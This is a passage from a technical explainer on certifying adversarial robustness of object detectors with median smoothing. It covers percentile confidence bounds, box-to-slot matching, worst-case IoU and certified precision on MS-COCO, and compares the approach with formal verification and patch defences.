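
and the user picks the largest j for which this sum is at least c.

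This is a standard technique in statistics. *Confidence interval for a median and other quantiles*, a section of a medical statistics textbook, builds its intervals on the same binomial count. In *Tight Distribution-Free Confidence Intervals for Local Quantile Regression*, Jang and Candès (2023) give a proof that covers every distribution, including discrete ones. They also cite Bahadur and Savage's 1956 result that no comparable method exists for averages. Unless the possible distributions are restricted, two that are almost impossible to tell apart from samples can have averages that differ by any amount. Sampling therefore separates averages from percentiles in the same way as the adversary does.

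In the formula that Chiang and colleagues print for the upper limit, the sum mistakenly runs from i = 1 to k instead of from 0 to k − 1. With a single noisy copy, the output has a 7.5% chance of exceeding the 92.5th percentile. The sum from 0 to k − 1 gives 7.5%, but the printed sum gives 92.5%. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Lehmann and Paromau, 2025), which uses the same technique to study how much a model's test score varies between training runs, ends its sum one place below the upper index, as the corrected formula does.

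The error in the printed sum hardly matters with thousands of copies. Chiang and colleagues used n = 2,000, σ = 0.25, ε = 0.36 and c = 99.999%. The correct sum gives k = 1,899 for the upper limit and j = 102 for the lower one. The printed sum gives k = 1,898, which falls just short of the stated confidence.

A normal approximation shows where these numbers come from. On average, np₊ = 1,850 outputs lie at or below the 92.5th percentile, with a standard deviation of √(np₊(1 − p₊)), or about 11.8. Adding 4.26 standard deviations, or about 50, for 99.999% confidence gives an index of about 1,900.

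The limits K₁₀₂ and K₁₈₉₉ are roughly the 5th and 95th percentiles of the sample. For the box edge, they typically lie about 8.2 pixels from 320, so sampling error adds one pixel to the margin of 7.2. For an average, the allowance for sampling error was about 27 pixels because it grew with the image's width.

| Noisy copies | Position of the upper limit in the sorted list | Typical upper limit for the edge |
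|---|---|---|
| 148 | 148 | 333.0 |
| 2,000 | 1,899 | 328.2 |
| 10,000 | about 9,360 | 327.6 |
| 100,000 | about 92,860 | 327.3 |
| no sampling error | – | 327.2 |

The positions depend on n, p, ε/σ and c, but not on the outputs, so the user can calculate them once and apply them to every image. The user must fix them before seeing the outputs, because the stated confidence would no longer hold if someone looked at the sorted outputs and then chose a position just below a large gap.

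Both limits are values that the base model produced on some noisy copy. Wu and colleagues count this as an advantage when they certify an agent's total reward in a game, where the percentile bound is a total that the agent collected in one of the sampled games. But Lehmann and Paromau point out that the default percentile functions in Python's NumPy library and in R interpolate between neighbouring order statistics, so they can return a value that the model never produced, such as 4.5 from label codes of 3 and 6. Chiang and colleagues avoid this by taking the 1,000th of 2,000 sorted values as the median.

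### The largest radius that n copies can certify

The upper limit cannot be higher than K_n, the largest output in the sample. If K_n is not high enough with confidence c, the certificate has no upper limit.

K_n is too low only if all n outputs lie below the true p₊ percentile, which has probability at most p₊ⁿ. The user therefore needs p₊ⁿ ≤ 1 − c. Substituting the definition of p₊ and solving for ε gives the largest radius with a finite upper limit:

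ε_max = σ(Φ⁻¹((1 − c)^(1/n)) − Φ⁻¹(p)).

With n = 2,000 and c = 99.999%, (1 − c)^(1/n) is 0.9943, and Φ⁻¹(0.9943) is 2.53. For the median at σ = 0.25, the largest certifiable radius is 0.25 × 2.53, or about 0.63. No base model can be certified at a larger radius with these settings, even one that always gives the same output.

The condition also gives the smallest number of copies needed for a given radius. At ε = 0.36 the user needs at least 148 copies, and with exactly 148 the upper limit is the largest output in the sample, as in the table. Lehmann and Paromau derive a minimum sample size for their training runs in the same way.

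Cohen and colleagues obtained the same formula for classifiers when every noisy copy receives the same label. They stress how slowly the radius grows with the number of copies, n. Increasing n from 2,000 to 100,000 raises the largest radius for the median only from 0.63 to 0.92, and a radius of 1, which is four times σ, would require about 364,000 copies.

At the largest certifiable radius, a regression model's interval stretches from the smallest output in the sample to the largest, so one extreme output on each side determines it. A classifier's certificate doesn't weaken in this way, because it guarantees the same label at any certified radius. A user who wants narrow intervals can choose a radius well below the maximum or draw more noisy copies.

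For percentiles far from the median, one of the two limits is finite only up to a smaller radius. For the 90th percentile with the same settings, the upper limit is finite up to a radius of 0.31 and the lower limit up to 0.95.

### Certifying many outputs at once

An object detector returns many numbers, and each has a lower and an upper limit that can fail by chance in the sampling. If each of m limits fails with probability at most 1 − c, the probability that at least one fails is at most m(1 − c), by the union bound. This holds even if the failures are related, so the user can compute every limit from the same n noisy copies.

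Chiang and colleagues set c = 99.999% for each limit separately. A box with its label has five numbers and ten limits, so all ten hold at once with at least 99.99% confidence. A list of 100 boxes has 1,000 limits, and the joint confidence drops to 99%. A set of 5,000 images with 100 boxes each would have 5 million limits, of which up to 50 could be expected to fail. These failures would barely affect a benchmark score, but they mean that the 99.999% confidence does not apply to the whole set of results.

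Raising the joint confidence loosens the limits only slightly. For all 1,000 limits for one image to hold with 99.999% confidence, each may fail with probability at most one in 100 million. With 2,000 copies, the upper limit moves from the 1,899th position to about the 1,912th, which adds roughly a third of a pixel to the box edge. The largest certifiable radius drops from 0.63 to 0.59.

The adversary's choice of perturbation needs no such correction, because the percentile theorem covers every allowed perturbation and all the intervals therefore hold at once. However, treating each number separately makes the combined guarantee pessimistic. The certificate allows for a single perturbation that moves the left edge of a box as far right as possible and also moves the top edge as far down as possible, though probably no single perturbation does both.

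Taking separate medians also means that the base model could have produced each coordinate of the smoothed box, but not necessarily the whole box. Suppose three equally common predictions have left and right edges at (0, 10), (5, 30) and (20, 25). The median edges are 5 and 25, a pair that no prediction had. The result is still a valid box, because the median left edge can never lie to the right of the median right edge.

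### The true median and the sampled one

The certificate applies to the true median, which would take infinitely many noisy copies to compute. The user sees the median of a finite sample, which changes slightly with each new draw of noise. For the box edge with 2,000 copies, the sampled median has a standard deviation of only about 0.14 pixels. But an attack may make the outputs more spread out, and the sampled median could land outside the certified interval even though the true median is inside.

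Cohen and colleagues handle this for classifiers by letting the smoothed model abstain when the vote is too close. At σ = 0.25, their ImageNet classifier abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 noisy copies of each, and on 1% when it used 10,000. The detection procedure from Chiang and colleagues has no such test and always reports the sampled median.

A small change to the percentile theorem extends it to the sampled median. With 2,000 copies, the sampled median has about a one in 100,000 chance of exceeding the true 54.7th percentile, whatever the distribution of the outputs. The user can therefore apply the theorem with p = 0.547 to get an upper limit for the sampled median under attack, and get the lower limit in the same way. At ε/σ = 1.44, the upper percentile rises from 92.5% to 94.0%, and the margin for the box edge grows from 7.2 to 7.8 pixels before the allowance for estimating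 that percentile.

These confidence levels assume that the noise is independent of the input. If the system reuses the same 2,000 noise patterns for every image, an adversary who knows them can choose a perturbation that exploits them. The sampled model is then deterministic, and the theorem's guarantee does not apply to it. Drawing fresh noise for each input from a source the adversary cannot predict removes this risk.

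### The cost of n runs per input

Every noisy copy requires a full run of the base model. Chiang and colleagues used 2,000 copies per image, so their evaluation took 2,000 times as much computation as running the detector once. Sorting the outputs and looking up two positions take almost no time by comparison.

After sorting the outputs from one set of runs, a user can read off the median, any other percentile, and the certified interval for every ε up to the maximum. Changing σ requires new runs, because it changes the distribution of the outputs.

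The allowance for sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many copies. For the box edge, going from 2,000 to 100,000 copies narrows the margin by less than a pixel. When an interval is much too wide, the cause is usually the spread of the outputs, which more sampling does not reduce.

Predictions need fewer copies than certificates. Cohen and colleagues' classifier took 0.15 seconds to label an image with 100 copies and 110 seconds to certify one with 100,000. The median of 100 copies is also a reasonable prediction for the box edge, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 pixels. But a guarantee for a median computed from so few copies has to be wider. To cover it with the same confidence as before, the user would have to apply the theorem with p at about 0.7, which would increase the margin to almost 10 pixels.

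A reviewer of the paper by Chiang and colleagues objected that it did not discuss speed, although applications such as self-driving cars limit how long a detector may take. For a camera that records 30 frames per second, smoothing with 2,000 copies of each frame would require 60,000 detector runs per second, and smoothing with 100 copies would require 3,000.

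## Object detection: turning a changing list of boxes into a fixed set of numbers

The percentile theorem applies to a function that turns an image into a single number, such as the left edge of the third box on a detector's list. But detectors return their boxes in no particular order, and the number of boxes varies from one noisy copy to the next. The third box may be a car in one copy and a dog in another, so a median over the copies would be a poor estimate of either object's left edge.

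Chiang and colleagues therefore convert each list into a fixed-length vector of slots, each holding one box. Ideally, a given slot holds the box for the same object in every noisy copy.

### Matching without a reference

The proof fails if the user runs the detector on the received image and matches the boxes in each noisy copy to that output. Choosing the box that overlaps each reference box the most would probably line the boxes up well, but the adversary's change would move the reference boxes too, so the base model would no longer be a fixed function. Recomputing clipping limits for each input breaks the proof in the same way.

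The conversion may therefore use only the noisy copy, not the received image or the other copies. Any fixed rule that meets this condition gives a valid certificate, even if it lines the boxes up badly. A bad rule puts different objects in the same slot in different copies, which spreads out the values there and widens the interval.

### The conversion step by step

Chiang and colleagues process each of the 2,000 noisy copies of an image as follows:

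1. A denoising network removes most of the noise.
2. The detector runs on the cleaned copy and returns its list of boxes, after non-maximum suppression.
3. The procedure splits the list into bins by label, by location or by both. For location, it divides the image into a 3 × 3 grid and assigns each box to the cell that contains its centre.
4. Within each bin, it sorts the boxes by objectness score or by the position of their centres.
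5. It writes each box into a slot as five numbers: the four edge positions and a number that stands for the label.
6. It fills the remaining slots with ∞, so that every copy gives a vector of the same length.

The user then takes the median of each number across the copies, computes lower and upper limits for that median, and turns the medians back into boxes. A slot with a median of ∞ contains no box.

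The six steps together form the base model, so the denoiser needs no separate proof. Denoising makes the boxes more consistent across copies without retraining the detector.

When sorting boxes by centre, Chiang and colleagues sort vertically first and then horizontally, because horizontal position seems to be more informative. This explanation makes sense if the second sort sets the final order and the first only breaks ties, so that the boxes in a bin run from left to right.

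Filling the empty slots with ∞ also gives a guarantee against false boxes. With 2,000 copies and ε/σ = 1.44, the lower limit is the 102nd smallest value. If a slot holds a box in at most 101 copies, the lower limit is ∞, and no allowed perturbation can make a box appear there.

### Three boxes, one of which comes and goes

Suppose an image contains a dog and two cars, with left edges at pixels 50, 250 and 450. The detector finds both cars in every noisy copy but misses the dog in 10% of them. Without bins, sorting from left to right gives these slots:

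| Slot | Left edge in 90% of copies | Left edge in 10% of copies | Median | Upper limit at ε/σ = 1.44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 (dog) | 250 (first car) | 50 | 250 |
| 2 | 250 (first car) | 450 (second car) | 250 | 450 |
| 3 | 450 (second car) | ∞ | 450 | ∞ |

The medians are right for all three boxes, but the certificate is useless. The 92.5th percentile falls among the copies without a dog box, where both cars have moved up one slot. The detector put the cars in the same place every time, so their wide intervals come entirely from how boxes are matched to slots.

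Binning by label stops the unstable dog detection from affecting the cars' intervals. The dog has its own bin, with a left edge of 50 in 90% of the copies and ∞ in the rest. Its upper limit is still infinite, which is reasonable, because an attack might well make the dog disappear. The bin for cars contains 250 and 450 in every copy, so both cars' intervals have zero width. Binning by location would have the same effect if the three boxes' centres lay in different cells. If the unstable object were a third car in the same cell as the other two, neither kind of binning would help.

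Missing boxes can also make the prediction itself wrong. Suppose a bicycle, a truck and a car have left edges at 50, 150 and 300. The detector always finds the car but misses the bicycle in 30% of the copies and, independently, the truck in 30%. Without bins, the second slot holds the truck in 49% of the copies, the car in 42% and nothing in 9%, so its median left edge is 300. The third slot is empty in 51% of the copies, so its median is ∞. The smoothed detector reports a bicycle and a car but no truck, although the base detector found the truck in 70% of the copies. With label bins, it reports all three.

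### How often a box must appear

At ε/σ = 1.44, a slot's upper limits are finite only if a box fills it in at least 92.5% of all possible noisy copies. In a sample of 2,000 copies, the upper limit is the 1,899th smallest value, so at least 1,899 copies (about 95%) must have a box in the slot.

Sampling thus rules out some boxes that meet the exact condition. A box that appears 94% of the time in the long run has about a 4% chance of appearing in at least 1,899 of 2,000 samples. At 95% the chance is a little over half, and at 96% it is about 99%.

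This requirement is strict. A detector that finds a faint pedestrian in nine out of ten very noisy images is doing well, but the pedestrian gets no certificate. Even when an object is detected often enough, its edges must also agree closely for the interval to be narrow.

### Faults in the construction

The conversion has several faults that can worsen the prediction or widen the interval, but the certificate stays valid because the conversion is still a fixed function of the noisy copy.

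A median box can combine edges from different objects. Suppose the truck in the earlier example runs from pixel 150 to 400 and the car from 300 to 350. The median left edge in the second slot is 300, which is the car's edge. The right edge is 350 in 42% of the copies, 400 in 49% and ∞ in 9%, so its median is 400, which is the truck's edge. The smoothed box runs from 300 to 400 and fits neither vehicle. Chiang and colleagues write that the median selects one of two distinct boxes instead of averaging them, but this is true only of each edge separately.

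Treating the label as a number causes a different problem, because the order of the labels is arbitrary. Suppose "car" is 3, "motorcycle" is 4 and "bus" is 6. If the detector labels an object as a car in 45% of the copies, a motorcycle in 10% and a bus in 45%, the median label is "motorcycle".

Renumbering the labels can also change which ones get a certificate. A label is certified if its lower and upper limits are equal. With 2,000 copies, this allows at most 101 copies with a smaller number and at most 101 with a larger number or no box. If the detector labels an object correctly in 1,800 copies, the label is certified when the 200 wrong labels are split evenly between smaller and larger numbers, but not when all 200 are larger.

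Label bins remove this dependence on the numbering. Every box in the bin for cars has the label 3, so the fifth number in each slot is either 3 or ∞. When an object's label changes, its box moves to another bin and counts as missing from the first. Objects with uncertain labels can therefore disappear from the output. If the detector calls an object a car in 40% of the copies, a bus in 30% and a truck in 30%, the median is ∞ in all three bins, even though the detector found the object in every copy.

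Location bins have a similar problem at the grid lines. In a 640 × 480 pixel image, the vertical lines are near pixels 213 and 427. If a box's centre varies with a standard deviation of 5 pixels, it must be at least 8.2 pixels from a line to stay on the same side in 95% of the copies. The strips within 8.2 pixels of the four grid lines cover about 12% of the image. A box centred in one of these strips will usually get no certificate, even if its edges barely move. A finer grid would separate more objects but also add more strips.

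Crowded scenes are the hardest to certify, and bins help little when twenty people stand in the same cell. With left-to-right sorting, an object reliably keeps its slot only if the detector also finds every object before it in the bin. Suppose the detector misses each person in a crowd in 2% of the copies, independently of the others. The second person from the left is then in the right slot in 96% of the copies and the third in 94%, so only the first two are likely to pass. Even if the detector missed each person in only 1% of the copies, about five would pass. False detections cause a similar problem by pushing later boxes down a slot.

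### What sorting and binning contribute

Chiang and colleagues tested eight combinations of binning and sorting on the 5,000 test images of MS-COCO, a benchmark of everyday photographs. All eight used YOLOv3 as the base detector and an ε/σ of 1.44. The table shows the smoothed detector's average precision on unaltered images and its certified average precision, a lower bound under every allowed perturbation. The base detector scores 48.66% on unaltered images.

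| Bins | Sorted by | Average precision | Certified average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Objectness | 17.60% | 1.24% |
| None | Location | 21.51% | 1.24% |
| Label | Objectness | 25.27% | 2.67% |
| Label | Location | 29.75% | 3.32% |
| Location | Objectness | 27.48% | 3.23% |
| Location | Location | 28.90% | 2.67% |
| Both | Objectness | 30.32% | 3.97% |
| Both | Location | 32.04% | 4.18% |

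The detector, the denoiser and the noise level were the same in every row, so the differences come from the matching. With location sorting, using both kinds of bins raised the certified score from 1.24% to 4.18% and the score on unaltered images by more than ten points. Label bins alone achieved most of this improvement.

For confident detections, the bins mainly help to certify objects that the smoothed detector would find without them. When boxes were sorted by location and only those with an objectness score above 0.8 were kept, the detector found 19.8% of the true objects without bins and 20.9% with both kinds of bins. The share of true objects with a certifiably correct box rose from 6.8% to 11.4%.

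The sorting method matters less. Sorting by location gave better results on unaltered images in all four comparisons, but its effect on the certified score was mixed. With location bins, it lowered that score from 3.23% to 2.67%.

Lowering the objectness threshold from 0.8 to 0.1 lets in many doubtful boxes. Without bins, this raised the share of objects with a certifiably correct box from 6.0% to 7.0% when boxes were sorted by objectness, but lowered it from 6.8% to 3.8% when they were sorted by location. Doubtful boxes probably appear in some noisy copies and not in others. Sorting by objectness puts them at the end of the list, where they mostly displace each other. Sorting by location can put them ahead of reliable boxes, which then change slots. Even with objectness sorting, two boxes with similar scores swap slots whenever the noise reverses their order.

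One reviewer of the paper by Chiang and colleagues called these methods "tricks" and thought they belonged at a computer vision conference. Another pointed out that the draft tested only 500 images, too few to distinguish between the sorting methods. The final version uses all 5,000 but gives no error bars. It reports the best combination twice, with certified scores of 4.18% and 4.21%, so redrawing the noise probably changes the score very little, though a different set of images might change it more. The improvement from binning is large enough to be convincing, but the 0.21-point gap between the two sorting methods when both kinds of bins are used may not be real.

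### Later approaches

Chiang and colleagues suggested that a learned conversion might work better than sorting and binning by hand, but none seems to have appeared since. In their 2026 review of certified object detection, Lébé and colleagues list matching among the effects a certificate must account for, and the only smoothing method they discuss is median smoothing. Other researchers have avoided the matching problem. *COMMIT* (2024), for example, certifies a single box, for the vehicle in front.

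*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) compares whole outputs instead of separate numbers. The user chooses how to measure the distance between outputs, such as 1 − IoU for two boxes. The smoothed model returns the noisy output with the smallest median distance to the others. This output lies near the centre of a tight group containing at least half of the noisy outputs.

To certify this output, the user finds a radius R around it that contains most of the noisy outputs. With Kumar and Goldstein's settings, the required share at ε/σ = 1.44 is about 96%. The bound on yes-or-no events then guarantees that more than half of the outputs stay within R under any allowed perturbation. Under attack, the model also returns the centre of a group containing about half of the outputs. The two groups are large enough that they must share at least one output, so the new centre is at most 3R from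 the old one.

Kumar and Goldstein tested this on a face detector with 50 photographs. For perturbations up to length 0.5, with ε/σ = 2, the typical certificate guaranteed an IoU of at least 0.8 between the boxes before and after an attack. But because of the factor of 3, even guaranteeing an IoU of 0.5 requires R to be at most 1/6. When ε/σ = 1.44, this means about 96% of the noisy boxes must have an IoU of at least 0.83 with the central one.

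The test involved only one box per image. Extending the method to many boxes requires a distance between whole lists. The user could treat all the boxes as one region of pixels, but the box around a bus would then be indistinguishable from the boxes around two cars parked end to end. Unlike bins, a single distance also cannot confine the effect of an unstable object, because one box that appears and disappears increases the distance for the whole list.

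Another way to get fixed slots is to use the detector's output before non-maximum suppression. Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026) do this for the YOLO family of detectors in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*. For a 640 × 640 pixel image, the network always outputs 25,200 candidate boxes, each at a fixed position in the output, so they need no sorting. The method uses randomly perturbed images to estimate a range for every output number. It then solves an optimisation problem to check that suppression leaves a correct box for every combination of values within those ranges.

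This guarantee is weaker in that it covers random perturbations rather than every possible one. With 98% confidence, a perturbation drawn from the chosen distribution has at most a 2% chance of making the object disappear. An adversary could search for a perturbation in that 2%. But the guarantee applies to the original detector, without smoothing.

Percentile limits on the same raw numbers would hold for every perturbation of bounded length, so a user might be able to combine the two methods. But the user would need limits for about two million numbers at once, and the check on suppression would have to succeed for every combination of values within those limits, including many that no image could produce.

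## Object detection: what was certified on MS-COCO, and how loose the bound is

After the conversion to slots, every box has a lower and an upper limit for each of its four edges. Users want to know whether the box still surrounds the object, so Chiang and colleagues reduce these limits to one number, the lowest IoU with the true box that any box within the limits can have. If this number is above 0.5 and the two limits for the label are equal, the box is certifiably correct.

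### The worst box within the limits

To find the lowest IoU of any box within the limits, it is enough to check the 16 boxes that have each of their four edges at one of its two limits. *Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) shows that the IoU falls as any edge moves away from its true position, wherever the other three edges are, so the lowest IoU occurs when every edge is at a limit.

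IoU falls when the predicted box's left edge moves left beyond the true edge, which adds to the combined area but not the shared area, and also when it moves right into the true box, which removes shared area. Moving right may also trim parts of the predicted box that stick out above or below the true one, but never enough to make up for the loss. The lowest IoU along the edge's interval is therefore at one of the two ends. The same holds for the other edges, so the worst box is one of the 16.

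Suppose the true box measures 100 × 100 pixels and the median box matches it exactly. The table shows three of the 16 extreme boxes.

| Extreme box | IoU if edges can move ±10 pixels | IoU if edges can move ±15 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| All edges inward | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| All edges outward | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Whole box shifted diagonally | 0.68 | 0.57 |

The other extreme boxes fall between the best and worst of these. At ±10 pixels, the worst box is 80 × 80 and covers 6,400 of the true box's 10,000 square pixels, so the box is certifiably correct. At ±15, the worst box is 70 × 70 and the certificate fails.

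The break-even point is 14.6 pixels, or about 15% of the box's side. Small objects therefore need much narrower intervals. The box edge in the earlier examples had a margin of 8.2 pixels after sampling error. With that margin on every edge, a perfectly placed square box passes only if its sides are at least 56 pixels long.

The worst-case IoU is lower when the prediction is inaccurate. If the median box is 10 pixels too far to the right, its IoU is 0.82, and the worst IoU at ±10 pixels drops from 0.64 to 0.55. The box with the lowest IoU is then no longer the smallest one, which is why the procedure checks all 16 boxes.

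The worst IoU is zero if the upper limit for the left edge reaches the lower limit for the right edge, because a box of zero width then fits within the limits. For example, this happens when an object is 20 pixels wide and its left and right edges can each move inward by 10 pixels. The same applies to the top and bottom edges. The procedure needs an explicit rule for these cases, because multiplying a negative width by a negative height would give a positive area.

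Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues compared computing the exact minimum IoU with a simpler method that bounds each arithmetic step of the IoU formula separately. In one test on runway images, given the same limits on the box edges, the simpler method certified 25% of the boxes, while using the exact minimum certified 97%.

Even the exact minimum is pessimistic, because it lets the four edges move independently. If an attack could only shift the whole box by up to 15 pixels in each direction, the lowest IoU would be 0.57 and the box would pass. Limits on the box's centre and size would account for this restriction. *IoUCert* (Brückner, Mercado and colleagues, 2026) calculates the exact lowest IoU from such limits by checking 169 candidate boxes. A smoothed detector could use the same calculation if it took percentiles of the centre, width and height instead of the edges. This would probably help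 when noise moves a box without resizing it much.

All of these calculations need the true box, which is available on a benchmark but not in deployment. A deployed system could instead compare the limits with the box it reports, but that would certify only that the box is stable, not that it is accurate.

### Certified precision, recall and average precision

Two standard measures describe a detector's accuracy. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects for which the detector reports a correct box. Chiang and colleagues define certified versions of both:

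certified recall = certifiably correct boxes / true objects

certified precision = certifiably correct boxes / largest possible number of reported boxes.

The denominator of certified precision is the largest number of boxes the smoothed detector could report under any allowed perturbation. An attack can lower precision by adding false boxes or spoiling correct ones, so the certified version has to allow for both.

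Raising the objectness threshold usually increases precision and lowers recall. Average precision summarises this trade-off as the area under the precision-recall curve. Chiang and colleagues calculate the certified values at five thresholds from 0.1 to 0.8 and add up the area under the resulting steps, which gives a lower bound on the area under the full curve.

For the paper's best combination of bins and sorting, a confidence threshold of 0.8 gives a certified recall of 11.4% and a certified precision of 29.7%. Their product is 3.4%, and the lower thresholds add about 0.8 percentage points, for a certified average precision of 4.2%. Most of the certified average precision therefore comes from the most confident detections.

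### The results

The main experiment used all 5,000 test images, with σ = 0.25, ε = 0.36 and 2,000 noisy copies of each image. The table shows the results for three base detectors with the best combination of bins and sorting.

| Base detector | Average precision of the base detector | Average precision after smoothing | Certified average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 48.66% | 31.93% | 4.21% |
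| Mask R-CNN | 51.28% | 30.53% | 1.67% |
| Faster R-CNN | 50.47% | 29.89% | 1.54% |

Smoothing lowers YOLOv3's score by about a third even without an attack, and the certificate guarantees only about an eighth of the remaining score.

The certified score is low partly because average precision combines losses in both recall and precision. At a threshold of 0.8, YOLOv3's certified recall is slightly more than half of its ordinary recall. Precision falls much further, from 91.9% to a certified 29.7%, because the number of correct boxes shrinks while the number of possible boxes grows by about 70%. Certified recall alone looks less bleak, reaching 16.0% in the best setting, or about one object in six.

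Mask R-CNN and Faster R-CNN, which first propose regions of the image and then classify them, score higher than YOLOv3 before smoothing, but their certified scores are about 60% lower. Chiang and colleagues call this surprising and do not explain it. After smoothing, all three detectors score within about two points of each other on unaltered images, so their medians are about equally good. The Mask R-CNN and Faster R-CNN boxes probably disappear or move in more of the noisy copies, which affects the outer percentiles much more than the median.

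The denoiser contributes more than any other part of the method. None of the base detectors was trained on images with this much noise. Without the denoiser, the smoothed YOLOv3's average precision drops from 32.04% to 9.49%, and its certified score from 4.18% to 0.44%. The denoiser raised the certified score eight- to tenfold with every type of binning Chiang and colleagues tried. They used a network that other researchers had trained for exactly this noise level, so a different σ would require a different denoiser. Training the detector on noisy images might improve the results further.

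They also varied ε, using the first 500 images and a threshold of 0.8. The first row of the table below gives ordinary precision and recall. The last column is recall divided by precision, expressed as the number of boxes the smoothed detector reports, or could report under attack, per 100 true objects.

| ε | Certified precision | Certified recall | Boxes per 100 true objects |
|---|---|---|---|
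| No attack | 89.30% | 16.07% | 18 |
| 0.10 | 63.13% | 13.46% | 21 |
| 0.25 | 41.39% | 10.79% | 26 |
| 0.36 | 28.86% | 9.10% | 32 |
| 0.50 | 15.82% | 6.78% | 43 |

Small perturbations reduce recall only slightly. At ε = 0.10, 84% of the objects that the smoothed detector finds still have a certifiably correct box, compared with 57% at 0.36 and 42% at 0.50. Precision falls faster than recall because the number of possible boxes grows as ε increases.

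The last column also reveals a mistake in the description of the method. Chiang and colleagues write that they bound the largest number of detections by counting all "certifiably non-empty entries", which literally means the slots that hold a box under every allowed perturbation. The number of such slots cannot exceed the number of boxes on the unaltered image, and it shrinks as ε grows. But the totals in the column start above 18 and rise with ε. The experiment must therefore have counted every slot that an attack might fill, which is the right way to get an upper bound, so only the wording is wrong.

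### How small a perturbation of 0.36 is

Chiang and colleagues do not give the detector's input size, but 416 × 416 pixels is common for YOLOv3. An image of this size has 519,168 colour values, so a perturbation of length 0.36 spread evenly over them changes each by 0.36/√519,168 = 0.0005, or 0.13 of a grey level. For a 640 × 480 image, the change is 0.10 of a grey level.

Ordinary image files store whole grey levels, so rounding would erase a change this small. An attacker limited to whole levels could change about 8,400 of the 519,168 values (1.6%) by one level each. Changing every value by one level takes a perturbation of length 2.8, nearly eight times the certified limit.

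With 2,000 copies, the largest certifiable radius is about 2.5 times σ. Covering a change of one grey level in every value would therefore require a σ of at least 1.1, which is more than the whole range from black to white.

The perturbations in the MS-COCO experiment are tiny, but a guarantee against them is not trivial, because changes averaging a fraction of a grey level can seriously damage an undefended detector. Lébé and colleagues trained the SSD detector to find runways in 1024 × 1024 images from the LARD dataset and attacked it with ε = 1, an average change of 0.14 of a grey level per value. Its mean average precision fell from 95.1 to 1.6. An attacker does not have to spread the change evenly, and runways take up only a small part of these images.

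### How loose the bound is

A detector's worst-case performance under attack lies between the certified lower bound and its measured performance under any actual attack. Chiang and colleagues attacked their best smoothed detector with DAG (Dense Adversary Generation), which aims to make a detector assign wrong labels. Recall fell by only 1.1%, whereas the certificate allows it to fall by almost half at a threshold of 0.8. They conclude that the bound is probably quite loose.

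The construction gives good reasons to expect this. It allows for the worst possible detector and for the worst position of every edge at once. It also calculates certified precision by dividing the smallest number of correct boxes by the largest number of possible boxes, although the perturbation that leaves the fewest correct boxes may not be the one that adds the most false ones.

The attack is weaker evidence because it took only 20 steps and estimated the best direction at each step from only five noisy copies, so much of the movement was probably random. It also targeted labels, while the certificate covers positions as well. Lébé and colleagues ran DAG for 100 steps against an undefended SSD and reduced the detector's score to zero, though with a much larger ε of 3. A longer attack on both labels and positions, with more noisy copies, would probably lower the smoothed detector's recall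 by more than 1.1%. The true loss at ε = 0.36 lies between 1.1% and the certificate's limit, and the experiment does little to narrow that range.

### Other guarantees for detectors

These results date from 2020, and nobody appears to have since published a better certified average precision for boxes on MS-COCO under all ℓ2-bounded perturbations. Later certificates on the same benchmark guarantee something different.

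Liu, Chi and colleagues tested eight YOLO models on 100 MS-COCO images with over 520 objects. Their guarantee covers random perturbations to the input of an unsmoothed detector. They allowed changes of one or two grey levels per value, far more than in the smoothing experiment. They then checked the verified detections using a million random perturbations and found that over 98% were robust.

Liu, Chi and colleagues also ran a standard gradient-based attack, and the resulting IoU differed from their guaranteed minimum by about 0.5 on average. Most of this gap is probably due to the attack finding damaging perturbations that random draws almost never produce. Brückner and colleagues call these certificates unsound. That is fair if the threat is an adversary, but the guarantee may be enough for sensor noise.

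Formal verification tracks the range of possible values through the network layer by layer, which covers every perturbation in a given set without sampling or smoothing. It can calculate the worst IoU from the output ranges, but it struggles with large networks. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues verified a network with three convolutional layers that finds one runway per image. When every colour value could change by up to 0.1 of a grey level, 97% of its boxes were certifiably correct, but at 0.2 of a grey level only 28% were. On their 256 × 256 images, perturbations of up to 0.2 of a grey level have a Euclidean length of at most 0.35, so a smoothing certificate at ε = 0.36 would cover them all.

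By 2026, Brückner and colleagues were verifying larger networks, including an SSD with 11 million parameters and small versions of YOLOv3, using 50 correctly handled images for each. For brightness changes of up to 0.1, they proved that the SSD's output stayed correct on 40 images and found counterexamples for the other 10, taking an average of 12 minutes per image. Adding 0.1 to every value of a 128 × 128 colour image is a perturbation of length 22, about 60 times the limit in the smoothing experiment. However, a brightness change shifts every value by the same amount, so the proof does not cover an adversary who can alter pixels individually.

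Brückner and colleagues leave images with several objects to future work. Full-sized detectors also require too much memory. Liu, Chi and colleagues estimate that even basic range tracking for a YOLO network with 640 × 640 images may need more than 5,000 GB. Smoothing handles both cases because it only needs to run the detector.

Stickers and other patches need separate defences, because the attacker can set the pixels inside a patch to anything, and a change of a single pixel from black to white already has length 1.73. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) divides the image with vertical and horizontal lines. For each line, it covers one side and runs an ordinary detector on the other, then does the same with the sides swapped. If a line does not cross the patch, covering the patch's side removes it completely, so the attacker cannot influence what the detector finds on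 the other side. An object is certified if, for every permitted position of the patch, the detector finds it on some side that does not contain the patch.

An earlier method, *DetectorGuard* (2021), could certify only about 10% of MS-COCO objects, even against a single patch that covered 1% of the image and lay far from the object. Xiang and colleagues certified roughly two to six times as many objects across their tests. Their method lowered accuracy on unaltered images by only about 1%, while smoothing lowered YOLOv3's score by a third. But the patch guarantee is weaker in one respect, because it ensures only that a box with the right label covers part of the object, not that the box fits. This is enough to stop a car from overlooking a pedestrian, but not to measure how far away the pedestrian is.

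*PatchDEMUX* (2025) certifies the list of labels for an image instead of boxes. On MS-COCO it reached a certified precision of 56% at a certified recall of 50%. These figures are far higher than any for certified boxes, but a direct comparison is misleading because the attack is different and the task is easier.

### Speed and security

The 2,000 runs per image are still an obstacle, and Lébé and colleagues judged in 2026 that median smoothing remains difficult to deploy where a detector has to respond quickly. The runs are independent, so enough processors could carry them out at the same time. Cullen and colleagues point to this as an advantage over range tracking, whose memory needs grow with the network. Parallel processing shortens the wait, but the total computation stays the same, which is a problem for a car or an aircraft with a limited power supply.

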